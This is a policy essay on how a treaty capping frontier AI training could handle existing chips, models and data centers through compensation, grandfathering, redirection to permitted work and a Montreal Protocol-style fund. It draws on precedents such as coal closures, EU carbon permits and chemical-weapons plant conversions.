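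They did receive public money, though not for closing. Britain's capacity market pays power plants to be available when demand is high, and coal plants could bid. The first auction, in 2014, cleared at £19.40 per kilowatt a year, so a plant of Ratcliffe's size could have earned up to about £39 million a year. *Countdown to 2025* (Evans, 2016), a tracker that Carbon Brief kept updating, records that Drax and Ratcliffe still held contracts for the winter of 2021–22, and that the owner of Kilroot in Northern Ireland won one to support its conversion to gas. These payments were for staying open, but they also made the last years easier for the owners. Ratcliffe was due to stop in 2022, but the government asked for more time, and its owner, Uniper, agreed to keep it running through the gas crisis, as Invezz's *UK’s last coal power plant at Ratcliffe-on-Soar shuts down* (2024) reports.

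Coal was certainly weak by then. Britain had opened no new coal capacity since 1986, so nobody had a recent investment to protect. Mining employed more than a million people at its peak but fewer than 50,000 by 1990. Renewable output doubled between 2013 and 2018, while electricity demand fell. Carbon Brief contrasts this with Germany, which built new coal plants around 2010 and where coal companies and unions slowed the decline.

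RWE and Uniper took the Netherlands to arbitration over its coal ban, but closed their coal plants in Britain without bringing a similar claim. This suggests that the plants' age mattered a great deal, since the Dutch plants were only a few years old, while Ratcliffe, one of the British plants, had been running since 1968.

Weakness is only part of the explanation. Coal still supplied nearly two-fifths of Britain's electricity when the carbon tax began, so the government took on a substantial industry and weakened it before setting an end date. It helped that the big power companies also owned gas plants, which gained when coal became more expensive. Ember's *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* (2024) also credits support for offshore wind and investment in the grid. Public money helped build coal's replacements, which made coal easier to give up.

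### A harder opponent than coal

AI companies, however, are in a very different position from British coal in 2015. Their machines are new, their sales are growing, and no cheaper substitute is pushing frontier training out of the market. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A company with that much cash could survive a large loss without compensation, which supports the moral case for not paying. But it could also afford a long political fight, and commitments on that scale give it a strong reason to start one.

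Developers have already opposed rules much milder than a cap on training. Anthropic publicly opposed an early version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that included no such cap and that the governor vetoed in 2024. It later endorsed SB 53, which also had no cap and which *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing 2026) calls far weaker.

Britain banned new coal plants six years before the end date, which suggests acting before the industry has more property to defend. The equivalent for AI would be to stop new frontier clusters early, then limit the existing ones as they age. But the early stop would have to overcome opposition from an industry at full strength. If the United States joined through a formal treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, so 34 opponents could block it if all 100 senators voted.

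## The case for exempting chips and models that already exist

Governments that can't afford to compensate AI companies, and lack the political support to overrule them, could exempt the chips and models the companies already own. Grandfathering these assets costs taxpayers nothing and spares owners some or all of the loss that would make them fight the agreement. But existing chips can be used to train frontier models, so a careless exemption could allow the training that the agreement is supposed to stop.

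### Four things a limit could leave alone

Grandfathering could apply to the possession of chips, their current uses, models already trained, or each party's share of a future quota.

| What is exempt | What the owner may do | Frontier training that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of chips | Keep them, under inspection, for permitted work | None while inspections work, but a quick restart if the agreement collapses |
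| Present use of chips | Carry on as before, including frontier training | About 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year for each cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Models already trained | Go on selling access to them | None, unless the exemption also covers further training |
| Share of a future quota | Train up to an allotment based on past holdings | Whatever the total quota permits |

At about 10^20 operations a second, a cluster of that size takes about 12 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

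The draft would exempt existing models and the possession of chips, but not frontier training. Scher and colleagues considered whether leaving the chips in place was too lenient. A country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more just to rebuild the chips and their supply chain if governments had dismantled them. They accept the shorter warning time in order to keep the benefits of existing AI. The exemption is also conditional. Gathering chips in declared facilities would make them easier to destroy if a country kept violating the agreement, according to notes on the treaty at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence.

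Exempting existing models is safe only if those models are safe. Scher and colleagues warn that once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. So this exemption becomes riskier the longer governments take to agree. Governments would also have to decide whether a finished but unreleased model counts as existing.

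Albert Wenger, an American venture capitalist who writes the blog Continuations, would also leave present use alone. His 2026 proposal, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, calls for a deal between the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers anyone can build. Wenger argues that the next step in the race, AI that improves itself, depends on huge additions of capacity, so even a crude cap would cause a significant delay. Owners would lose only their expansion plans. But they could keep training frontier models on existing clusters and fit those clusters with better chips. Nvidia's B200, for example, performs about 60% more operations per watt than the H100, so computing could keep growing under a cap measured in gigawatts.

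Dividing a training quota among developers is a separate decision from setting its total. Suppose governments allowed ten frontier runs a year and allotted them by past training. A developer that had done 60% of that training would get six. The total would still be ten, unless negotiators raised it to satisfy everyone. Something like this happened in the early years of the EU's carbon market, when each government drew up its own plan for handing out emission permits. Together they issued more than companies needed, and by the end of 2007 a permit cost almost nothing.

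### When an exemption makes sense

Lawyers usually defend exemptions on grounds of reliance, because it seems unfair to change the rules after people have invested under them. Another argument is economic: altering something old often costs more than building it properly in the first place. Shavell (2008) turned this economic argument into a test in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*.

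Shavell imagines a company whose safety device leaves a 7% risk of an accident. A new device costing $20,000 would cut the risk to 5%. If an accident would do $700,000 of damage, the new device would prevent $14,000 of expected damage, which is less than it costs, so the law should let the company keep the old one. If an accident would do $900,000 of damage, a $22,000 device that cut the risk to 4% would prevent $27,000 of expected damage, and the company should have to buy it. A newcomer with no device should meet the new standard in both cases, because it would get the device's full benefit rather than just the improvement over an old one.

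Other costs can change the answer. Shavell would grant an exemption when

*cost of the new precaution + cost of switching − resale value of the old one − upkeep of the old one > reduction in expected harm.*

Chips under inspection resemble the company's old safety device. Inspectors already remove much of the danger, so destroying the chips would only lengthen the warning time, at enormous cost. The case for exempting frontier training is much weaker. No law has capped it, so a cap would provide its full benefit rather than add to that of an earlier precaution. Shavell accepts exemptions for activities that no earlier rule covered, but only where switching is expensive, as it is for a factory that must be rebuilt to fit a smoke scrubber. He notes that the law doesn't exempt behavior that people can easily change, such as how fast they drive. Training seems closer to driving, because a developer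 can cancel its next run without rebuilding anything, although it loses the income.

Shavell is partly replying to Kaplow, who thinks exemptions discourage companies from planning for a change in the law. Shavell answers that this doesn't matter when regulators already dictate what companies do, because a factory that had to install the approved scrubber had no choice to make. AI companies were largely free to choose how many chips to buy, so Kaplow's objection still applies to them. Shavell also concedes that companies may enter a harmful activity early to qualify for an exemption, which *Grandfathering with Anticipation* examines in markets for natural resources.

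Shavell doubts the common claim that unstable rules scare off useful investment. Harmful activities tend to attract too much investment, because companies that obey the rules don't pay for the harm they still cause. He later found another reason to soften new laws. In 2008 he accepted that companies could insure themselves against legal change, but *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (Shavell 2014) argues that such insurance is largely unavailable, because a new law causes losses for many of an insurer's customers at once. A frontier limit would be an extreme case, since every chip owner would file a claim at the same time.

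The most practical argument for an exemption is that it can win consent. *Grandfathering* (Damon, Cole and colleagues, 2019) reviewed arrangements from long-lived common-property systems to climate negotiations. It found that grandfathering removes users' incentive to cut back before a rule arrives and can harm the environment, but is sometimes the only way to get the parties to negotiate. A quota based on past training could have both effects. A developer that had held back for safety reasons would get a small share, while the developer that had trained the most would have the strongest reason to sign.

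Different exemptions would also win over different companies. Huber (2011), a survey of American environmental law with case studies of trucking and pesticides, finds that the relief an industry gets depends heavily on what a rule would cost, and therefore on which companies are in the industry and how they compete. An exemption for possessing existing chips would be worth a lot to Amazon. Anthropic, which rents chips, would care more about the right to keep selling its models.

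### The exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The EU has already had to write exemptions for AI. *Article 111* of its AI Act covers products that reached the market before the rules applied to them, and an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 changed several of the dates. The Act sets safety and transparency duties but doesn't cap training, so it is more useful as an example of drafting than as evidence of what would persuade developers to accept a limit.

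| What already exists | On the market before | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| "High-risk" systems in private use | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Compliance by August 2, 2030 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Compliance by August 2, 2027 |
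| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Marking of their output as artificial by December 2, 2026 |
| Components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for border control | August 2, 2027 | Compliance by December 31, 2030 |

The exemption for high-risk systems in private use has no end date. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, a company that lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff can keep selling the same type and model with no extra duties until it significantly changes the design. The amendment also postponed the original cutoff of August 2026 by 16 to 24 months, which gave companies more time to qualify. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination "a loophole", as Agent Liability EU (2026) reports.

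Copying that rule into a frontier limit would be a serious mistake if the exemption covered training clusters, because a company could install one small cluster before the cutoff and then claim the exemption for every later cluster of the same design. A frontier limit should instead exempt individual chips by serial number. The EU was stricter with general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, and gave their developers two years to comply and no permanent exemption.

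### How much exemption is enough

Europe's carbon market helps show how much relief an industry needs, because economists have compared what companies received with what they stood to lose. Since 2005, power stations and factories in the EU have had to hand in a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. At first, governments gave away nearly all the permits, mostly based on past emissions.

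Power companies made large profits from free permits. Suppose a permit is worth €20 and a coal plant emits one ton of CO2 for each megawatt-hour of electricity. Even if the company got the permit for free, using it means giving up the €20 it could have sold for, so the company asks a higher price for its power. If the market price of electricity rises by €16 per megawatt-hour, customers pay the company that much more, though it paid nothing for the permit. In *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006), Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of the permits' value to their customers.

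Far fewer free permits would have protected the company in this example. If it had bought every permit, it would have lost €4 per megawatt-hour (€20 minus €16), and free permits for a fifth of its emissions would have covered that loss. More generally, if sales don't fall, the share of permits a company needs for free to preserve its profits equals the share of the cost it can't pass on to customers. Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky's *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program* (2010) reaches a similar result with a model of the American economy. In the model, giving away less than 15% of permits generally prevents losses in the most vulnerable industries, while giving away all of them in many cases more than doubles those industries' profits.

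Governments may not need to preserve profits if they only want to stop companies from moving abroad. In *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013) interviewed managers at 761 manufacturers in six European countries, asking how carbon pricing would affect each business with no free permits, and then with free permits for 80% of its emissions. They converted the answers into probabilities of relocation and calculated the fewest free permits that would keep the overall risk the same.

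| Allocation rule | Emissions with free permits | Share needed for the same risk to jobs | Share needed for the same risk of emissions moving abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on past emissions | 100% | 14.3% | 24.5% |
| From 2013 | 52.3% | 1.6% | 13.0% |

An earlier version of the study by Martin and colleagues put the overpayment at about €6.7 billion a year. The estimates are rough, because the researchers had to choose a probability to represent each answer, and sampling error alone could raise the 14.3% figure to about 31%. Even so, the EU gave away far more than it needed to.

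The savings come from giving permits to the firms whose decisions they would change. Relief is wasted on a firm that would leave even with it or stay without it. The EU instead exempted entire industries, mostly because they traded heavily with other countries, but Martin and colleagues found that trade was a poor guide to how vulnerable firms were. When AI companies threaten to move their data centers abroad, governments should likewise check whether relief would change that decision.

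Unlike a free carbon permit, which counts toward the cap and so adds no emissions, an exemption from a training ban adds training. Chip owners also couldn't count on passing their losses on to customers, because prices for permitted work could fall if many owners rushed into it.

The $1 billion cluster described earlier would earn $300 million a year without a limit and $180 million from permitted work alone. If scarcity tripled the earnings from frontier training, the whole cluster could earn $900 million a year from it, and the owner would need an exemption for only a sixth of the cluster to recover the full $300 million. But $1 billion bought about 32,000 H100s in 2025, and a sixth of those could complete about 170 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. MIRI's draft would ban every run above that size, so even an exemption just large enough to restore the owner's earnings could allow far more training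 than the limit is meant to permit.

### Terms that make an exemption end

Shavell accepts a permanent exemption for a house that stands too close to the road, because moving it will always be expensive and the benefit small. He objects to open-ended exemptions for old power plants, which get more expensive to maintain while cleaner technology improves. Chips are more like power plants, because better algorithms make an exempt cluster more dangerous as it ages. An exemption that expires about five years after the cutoff would still let most owners recover their investment.

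If governments did exempt some training, they would have to lower the ceiling over time. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to about 3 × 10^25 after one year and about 10^24 after four to keep new models from becoming more capable. A successful ban on research into better algorithms would let governments lower the ceiling more slowly.

Companies will try to stop the decline. The EU planned to reduce industry's free permits from 80% of a standard allocation in 2013 to 30% in 2020, but carbon-intensive industries persuaded lawmakers to keep the share at 100% for sectors that might move abroad. In 2023 the EU passed a law to end free permits for steel, cement and several other products by 2034, almost thirty years after its carbon market opened.

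The voting rule could matter as much as the date, because MIRI's draft would give the United States and China a veto each. Either country could end an exemption that lapsed unless both agreed to renew it, but if the exemption continued until both agreed to stop it, either could keep it in place for the sake of its own companies.

Upgrades are a good time to withdraw an exemption, because an owner that is already rebuilding can comply more cheaply. American zoning rules typically withdraw it when renovations cost more than a set share of a building's value, often 50%. Shavell warns that some owners will then avoid useful improvements to stay under the threshold. For data centers, governments should set the threshold in operations per second, since new chips can add a lot of computing without using more power. MIRI's draft similarly caps further training of models, and that cap should leave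 room to fix safety problems.

Sales are harder to handle. If a cluster stayed exempt after a sale, a large developer could buy several exempt clusters and link them for bigger runs. If the exemption ended on sale, owners would keep clusters that others could use better. Governments could let the exemption pass to the buyer but forbid the buyer to combine clusters. Closure raises a similar problem. The EU cancelled a plant's free permits when it shut, which discouraged companies from leaving but also rewarded them for keeping old plants open. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* finds that lighter rules for old plants can delay their replacement and even raise pollution.

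Any exemption based on past holdings favors whoever acquired chips and models first. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing, so a quota based on present ownership would leave less than a third for everyone else. China would have a particular grievance, because American export controls have restricted its access to the best chips since 2022 and such a quota would make its disadvantage permanent. A startup founded after the cutoff would have no exempt model to sell, and the ceiling in MIRI's draft would keep any new models it trained small.

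The EU's carbon market offers a partial remedy. From 2013, it based most free permits for industry on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product. Dirtier plants no longer got extra permits for their higher emissions, and new plants received permits on the same standard. An AI quota could similarly depend on how many people a company or country serves rather than how much AI training it has done.

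States with few chips would gain little from keeping what they have. Wenger suggests letting other countries build more data centers so that they can serve their own populations. Governments could restrict the new sites to inference, so latecomers could use AI without being allowed to train frontier models. But the same chips can be used for both inference and training, so each new site would need inspectors.

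## The case for redirecting data centers to permitted work

An exemption that lets owners keep their chips is worth little to them if the chips sit idle. Under redirection, data centers could still do permitted work, such as answering requests with approved models, building narrow AI (systems for one kind of task, such as reading medical scans) and running scientific simulations. Owners would lose only part of their income, so governments would have less to compensate.

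### Why the draft agreement keeps the chips running

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues present continued chip use as a reason for countries to join. Members could buy and run AI chips as long as inspectors could check the work. The coalition would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. But countries outside the coalition could still rent chips in member states over the internet, so the incentive would be fairly weak unless the coalition also cut off remote access, which the draft includes as an option.

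Others argue that governments should instead switch the chips off or destroy them. In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down all large clusters of AI chips. The main argument for destroying the chips is that other countries would have more warning if one country broke the agreement.

Scher and colleagues reject this because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so the extra time isn't clearly worth losing everything the chips could do. They say their plan balances political viability with effectiveness, and admit that the balance may not be optimal. Barnett, who would also keep existing models running, expects the downsides of restraint to become more obvious as people come to depend on AI. He treats switching chips off as a last resort for when countries don't trust the monitoring.

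Redirection would let data centers run very many copies of approved models, which could itself be dangerous. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. At eight chips per copy, a data center with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies. If the model could do AI research, those copies might find better algorithms without any large training run.

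In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter. Models have improved a lot since then, and Barnett warns that companies are racing to automate AI research. Governments that adopted a limit now might have to keep the newest models off the approved list. The leading developers would then lose income, and redirection is partly meant to win their support.

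### What a developer earns without a next model

A ban on frontier training would remove one of a developer's largest expenses without reducing its current sales. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a company with a gross margin of 50%, so serving customers costs half of what they pay. If the company uses half of its computing to serve customers, it can earn enough to pay for the other half, which it uses for research and training.

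Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing, half of it on training. Staff costs aside, a ban on training could affect the company in several ways.

| What the company does | Revenue | Computing cost | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban: serves customers with half, trains with half | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| Gives up the training half, and prices hold | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
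| Serves twice as much with all its chips, and prices fall 30% | $140 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| Serves twice as much with all its chips, and prices fall by half | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |

A developer with long rental contracts may not be able to give up the training half, because it would still owe the rent unless it could cancel. If it did cancel, the cloud company would lose what the developer saved.

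Real companies also have other costs. Epoch AI estimated from figures reported in late 2025 that Anthropic would spend $9.7 billion that year and bring in $4.5 billion in revenue. The spending included $4.1 billion on computing for training and research, $2.7 billion on computing for inference, and about $2.9 billion on everything else. Without the training and research computing, the loss would have shrunk from $5.2 billion to $1.1 billion. To break even, Anthropic would also have had to cut its other spending by more than a third, probably by laying off researchers. The company is much larger now, so these numbers are useful mainly for their proportions.

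A developer's savings also depend on how broad the ban is. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are a small fraction of developers' spending on research computing. A cap on the size of runs would therefore save developers little if they kept experimenting, although many experiments would lose their purpose if nobody could use the results in a larger model. MIRI's draft would save developers more because it would also ban much of the research.

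### Would freed chips make AI cheaper?

If every developer moved its training chips to inference, the extra supply could lower prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If all five devoted 60% of their computing to training and research, as Anthropic's 2025 spending suggests it did, a ban would free less than 30% of the world's capacity.

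Adding 30 chips to 70 that already serve customers would raise supply by about 43%, or more if many of the 70 were doing something else. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to serve AI models grows three- to fourfold a year, so the freed chips would add only three or four months of normal growth. Demand would need to grow by 43% to absorb them at the old price, and it appeared to be growing about tenfold a year.

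However, some of that demand exists because models keep getting better, and a limit would stop most of the improvement. Prices could fall sharply if new customers stopped arriving just as data centers switched their training chips to permitted work. Supply could also keep growing without new chips if engineers found ways to serve more requests with the old ones.

A developer would at least have longer to earn back what it spent on its last model. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced after four months, probably didn't last long enough to recover its development costs. Suppose a model cost $6 billion to develop and earns a gross profit of $1 billion in its first month, falling by 10% each month as prices drop. After four months it has recovered $3.4 billion. If nobody can release a better model, it breaks even in the ninth month and is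 profitable after that.

Several developers have models of similar quality, and without new ones they'd compete mostly on price. Models that anyone can download would also hold prices down, since the Epoch Brief found them only about four months behind the best closed models. Customers might stay with a model that has no successor because they'd have nothing better to switch to, but those who were paying partly for early access to the next model would have less reason to stay.

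An old model would gradually go out of date, but developers could slow this down. MIRI's draft would allow limited further training. Developers could also connect a model to a search engine or write better instructions for it, since neither changes its parameters.

### Which companies gain and which lose

Cloud companies would fare fairly well under redirection because they could rent their chips to other customers. Most of the world's AI computing power is already used by someone other than the five leading developers. Some cloud companies also earn money directly from inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from its models on partners' clouds as its own, and didn't pay for the computing. A partner on those terms would gain from extra sales but also bear much of the cost if prices fell. Owners that paid for very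 fast connections between chips could lose that investment, because inspectors might restrict the connections to prevent training.

Redirection would favor developers with many paying customers. A company that had spent heavily on its next model but had few customers for its current one would have little income to keep. It would have a strong reason to oppose the limit, or to demand enough time to finish the new model first.

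Chip makers would sell far fewer chips. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it grew from 100 units to 300, chip makers sold about 200 units that year. If governments then froze the stock at 300 and each chip lasted five years, chip makers would sell an average of 60 replacement units a year, a drop of 70%. Sales would be even lower at first, because two-thirds of the chips would be less than a year old.

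The draft treaty could make this worse for chip makers. The American and Chinese governments could cap production at replacements plus "modest expansion", and the treaty would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips, so Nvidia would have trouble persuading anyone to upgrade. The same cap would help companies that already own chips, because scarcity would support the prices they charge for renting them out. Redirection could then divide the industry, with cloud companies accepting a limit that chip makers still fought.

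Companies with unfinished data centers would have no existing business to redirect. Barnett points out that investors are financing these projects on the assumption that AI will keep improving. If demand for inference held up, a half-built site could open as an inference center, but a production cap might leave it without chips. The land and power connection would still have value, but a building designed for AI chips may suit few other tenants.

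### Science as a customer

Scientific work could use some of the freed chips. Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials and climate modeling. But training scientific models wouldn't keep a large data center busy for long. Evo 2, a DNA model the Arc Institute released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do that in about six hours.

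Evo 2 also exceeds the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and ESM3, a protein model from 2024, slightly exceeds it. Models like these would need permission from the treaty's technical body. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP and wouldn't need permission. Permission for the larger biological models shouldn't be automatic, because some could help people design dangerous viruses as well as medicines.

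Simulations could use far more computing than training these models, but not all of them suit AI chips, because some need more numerical precision. A 16-bit number holds about three significant digits, which is enough for much of AI, while a 64-bit number holds about 16 digits. Small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps in a simulation, so much work in quantum chemistry, turbulence and nuclear weapons needs 64-bit arithmetic. Simulations of how proteins move mostly need only 32 bits, and in 2021 Europe's main weather forecasting center switched its forecasting model to 32 bits to save computing.

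Nvidia has been giving up 64-bit speed to make its newest chips better at AI.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | 64-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 trillion | 67 trillion |
| B200 | About 2,250 trillion | About 40 trillion |
| B300 | About 2,250 trillion | About 1.3 trillion |

The rated 64-bit speed of 100,000 H100s is more than twice that of El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the world rankings in 2025. The same number of B300s would have about a twentieth of El Capitan's speed. Programmers can imitate 64-bit arithmetic by combining many low-precision operations, but this helps with only some calculations. The most expensive new data centers may therefore be the hardest to convert to traditional science.

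Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to separate AI from other work. An H100 limited to 64-bit arithmetic would still be useful for scientific work, but a B300 with the same limit would be almost worthless.

Public research programs are small compared with the AI industry. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, has 5,448 chips of roughly H100 strength, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. A data center with 100,000 H100s would match about four JUPITERs. Scientists want more computing than they get. INCITE, an American program that awards up to 60% of the time on some of the government's largest supercomputers, regularly turns applicants away. But the time is free, so the number of applicants doesn't show how much anyone would pay for it.

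Governments could buy computing time for scientists. The $1 billion cluster discussed earlier would hold about 32,000 H100s and lose $120 million a year under a limit. The US Department of Energy's main program for scientific computing has a budget of about $1 billion a year. Spending all of it on replacing lost income would cover about eight such clusters, or some 260,000 chips, and leave nothing for the program's own supercomputers.

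Buying computing time gives taxpayers research for their money, which compensation doesn't. It could also be cheap, since the owner of an idle chip should accept anything above the cost of running it. But a price that low would do little to offset the owner's loss. Science seems a good use for some of the spare H100s, but it can't replace the income from frontier training unless governments spend far more on scientific computing than they do now.

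### How chemical weapons plants were converted

Countries have redirected dangerous facilities before, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The treaty generally required governments to destroy their chemical weapons plants. A government could ask to keep a plant for peaceful work only "in exceptional cases of compelling need", and the member states had to approve the request. The government also had to pay for the inspections unless the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, decided otherwise.

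OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* lists the detailed conditions. The government had to destroy all specialized equipment and remove any features that set the buildings apart from an ordinary factory. The converted plant could not handle the chemicals on the treaty's two most restrictive lists. It also had to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory.

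Conversions had to be complete within six years of the treaty taking effect, with a separate deadline for countries that joined later. For ten years after a conversion, inspectors could enter at any time, see every area and take samples. After that, the executive council would decide what further checks to require.

Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons plants. By August 2025, they had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Only five countries had converted any. Some converted plants remain under inspection. OPCW (2025) records two inspections in 2024, both in Libya, which had joined the treaty twenty years earlier.

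These conversions show that countries will accept peaceful use of a former weapons site under strict conditions. They are weaker evidence that redirection wins over private companies, because most of the plants came from government weapons programs. A data center would also fail the treaty's test for conversion, because its owners would keep the specialized equipment, the chips, and could return to training far faster than a chemical company could rebuild a weapons plant.

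Governments could get closer to the chemical standard by making owners destroy the fast connections between chips, since training needs much more communication between chips than inference does. But owners could buy replacements, so inspectors would also have to watch for new equipment. Two visits a year might be enough for a converted chemical plant, but MIRI's draft calls for continuous checks at data centers, and those checks would have to last as long as the limit.

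## The case for a transition fund like the Montreal Protocol's

Somebody has to pay for converting and inspecting data centers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that wanted to keep a weapons plant normally paid for its conversion and inspection, which is easier for a rich country than a poor one. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a common fund. Rich members have used it since 1991 to cover poorer members' costs of complying, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) counts the Protocol among the precedents for an AI treaty, but also points out that the AI industry is much bigger than the one the Protocol regulated.

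### How the Multilateral Fund works

The Protocol's first targets included CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Developing countries had done little of the damage to the ozone layer and didn't want to give up cheap chemicals to repair it, and China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year qualified for the Fund's money and got later deadlines for phasing out the chemicals.

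Each donor's share follows the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's budget among its members, mostly by national income. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, which contains the Protocol's financial rules, requires donors to give this money on top of their other aid. The recipient's government must agree to each payment.

Donors and recipients have equal power over spending from the Montreal Protocol's fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, the fund's committee has seven members from each group, and decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. If all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. In MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, only the United States and China would have a veto.

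The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", so it deducts any savings. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on equipment that uses a safer gas. The new gas costs $300,000 a year more than CFCs, but the new machines save $100,000 a year in electricity. If the Fund covers two years of running costs, the grant is $2.4 million. The grant doesn't cover profit the owner might have made by expanding with CFCs.

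The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* lists the costs that qualify for funding, including patents, new equipment, retraining and, subject to cutoff dates, the early retirement of plants that are not replaced. Under the list, funders should also consider whether a plant could do other work before they pay to abandon it. Redirection would apply the same idea to data centers.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the fund's grants at $4.5 billion, for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The budgets that members adopted from 1991 to 2026 add up to $6.2 billion in the fund's figures, but that total counts some unspent money more than once.

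In November 2026, the Protocol's members agreed on $695 million for its fund for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million is new money, and $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, calls the package adequate. But the Protocol's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The package covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need.

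Every three years, donors decide how much to give, while recipients take on obligations that last for decades. Donors can also withdraw money between these decisions. In July 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that let the White House take back money for the Fund, as E&E News' *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block* reported. Holding contributions in escrow would protect an AI fund against this.

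### Paying China and India to stop making CFCs

Many of the Fund's grants helped factories switch from one chemical to another. The Fund also paid chemical companies to stop making CFCs altogether, which is closer to what a limit on frontier AI would require of developers.

By 1997 China made and used more ozone-depleting chemicals than any other country, and its use had grown by over 12% a year since 1986. According to the World Bank (2014), which ran many of the Fund's projects there, production was becoming more profitable and the alternatives couldn't compete. In those respects China's CFC industry was more like today's AI industry than Britain's aging coal plants were.

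The World Bank began by paying individual companies. This was slow and expensive, and it didn't control the national total, because one factory could convert while another expanded. From 1997 it worked with China on plans for whole sectors. Companies bid for contracts each year in what was effectively a reverse auction. The lowest cost per kilogram won, and payment depended on performance. Grants of $440 million helped China end more than 100,000 tons of production and 110,000 tons of use. An AI fund that paid for one cluster at a time would face the same problem, since an owner could stop training in one building and start in another.

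Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reports that China got $150 million for closing its CFC production and India got $82 million. India's figure took four years of haggling. India asked for $250 million, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. By the final meeting, India had come down to $101 million and the donors were offering $59 million. They settled within $2 million of the midpoint, so the "agreed" cost was less than half of the World Bank's estimate. Even so, India got more than China per metric ton of yearly production, about $3,600 against $3,000.

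India's government accepted the $82 million as the total it would receive for ending CFC production, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. The country's four producers had to stay under falling annual ceilings and stop production by 2010. The Fund was to pay $12 million immediately, $22 million over the next two years, and then $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. About 41% of the money would arrive in the first three years, which helped the companies develop new products but left the Fund less to withhold if they broke the ceilings later.

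China stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses in July 2007, two and a half years ahead of schedule, and India stopped in August 2008, also early. The Fund's committee later loosened both agreements to let the countries make small amounts for asthma inhalers. The World Bank says that monitors verified the conversions in each sector and certified that companies had dismantled their old equipment. That is encouraging, but the World Bank was assessing a project it managed.

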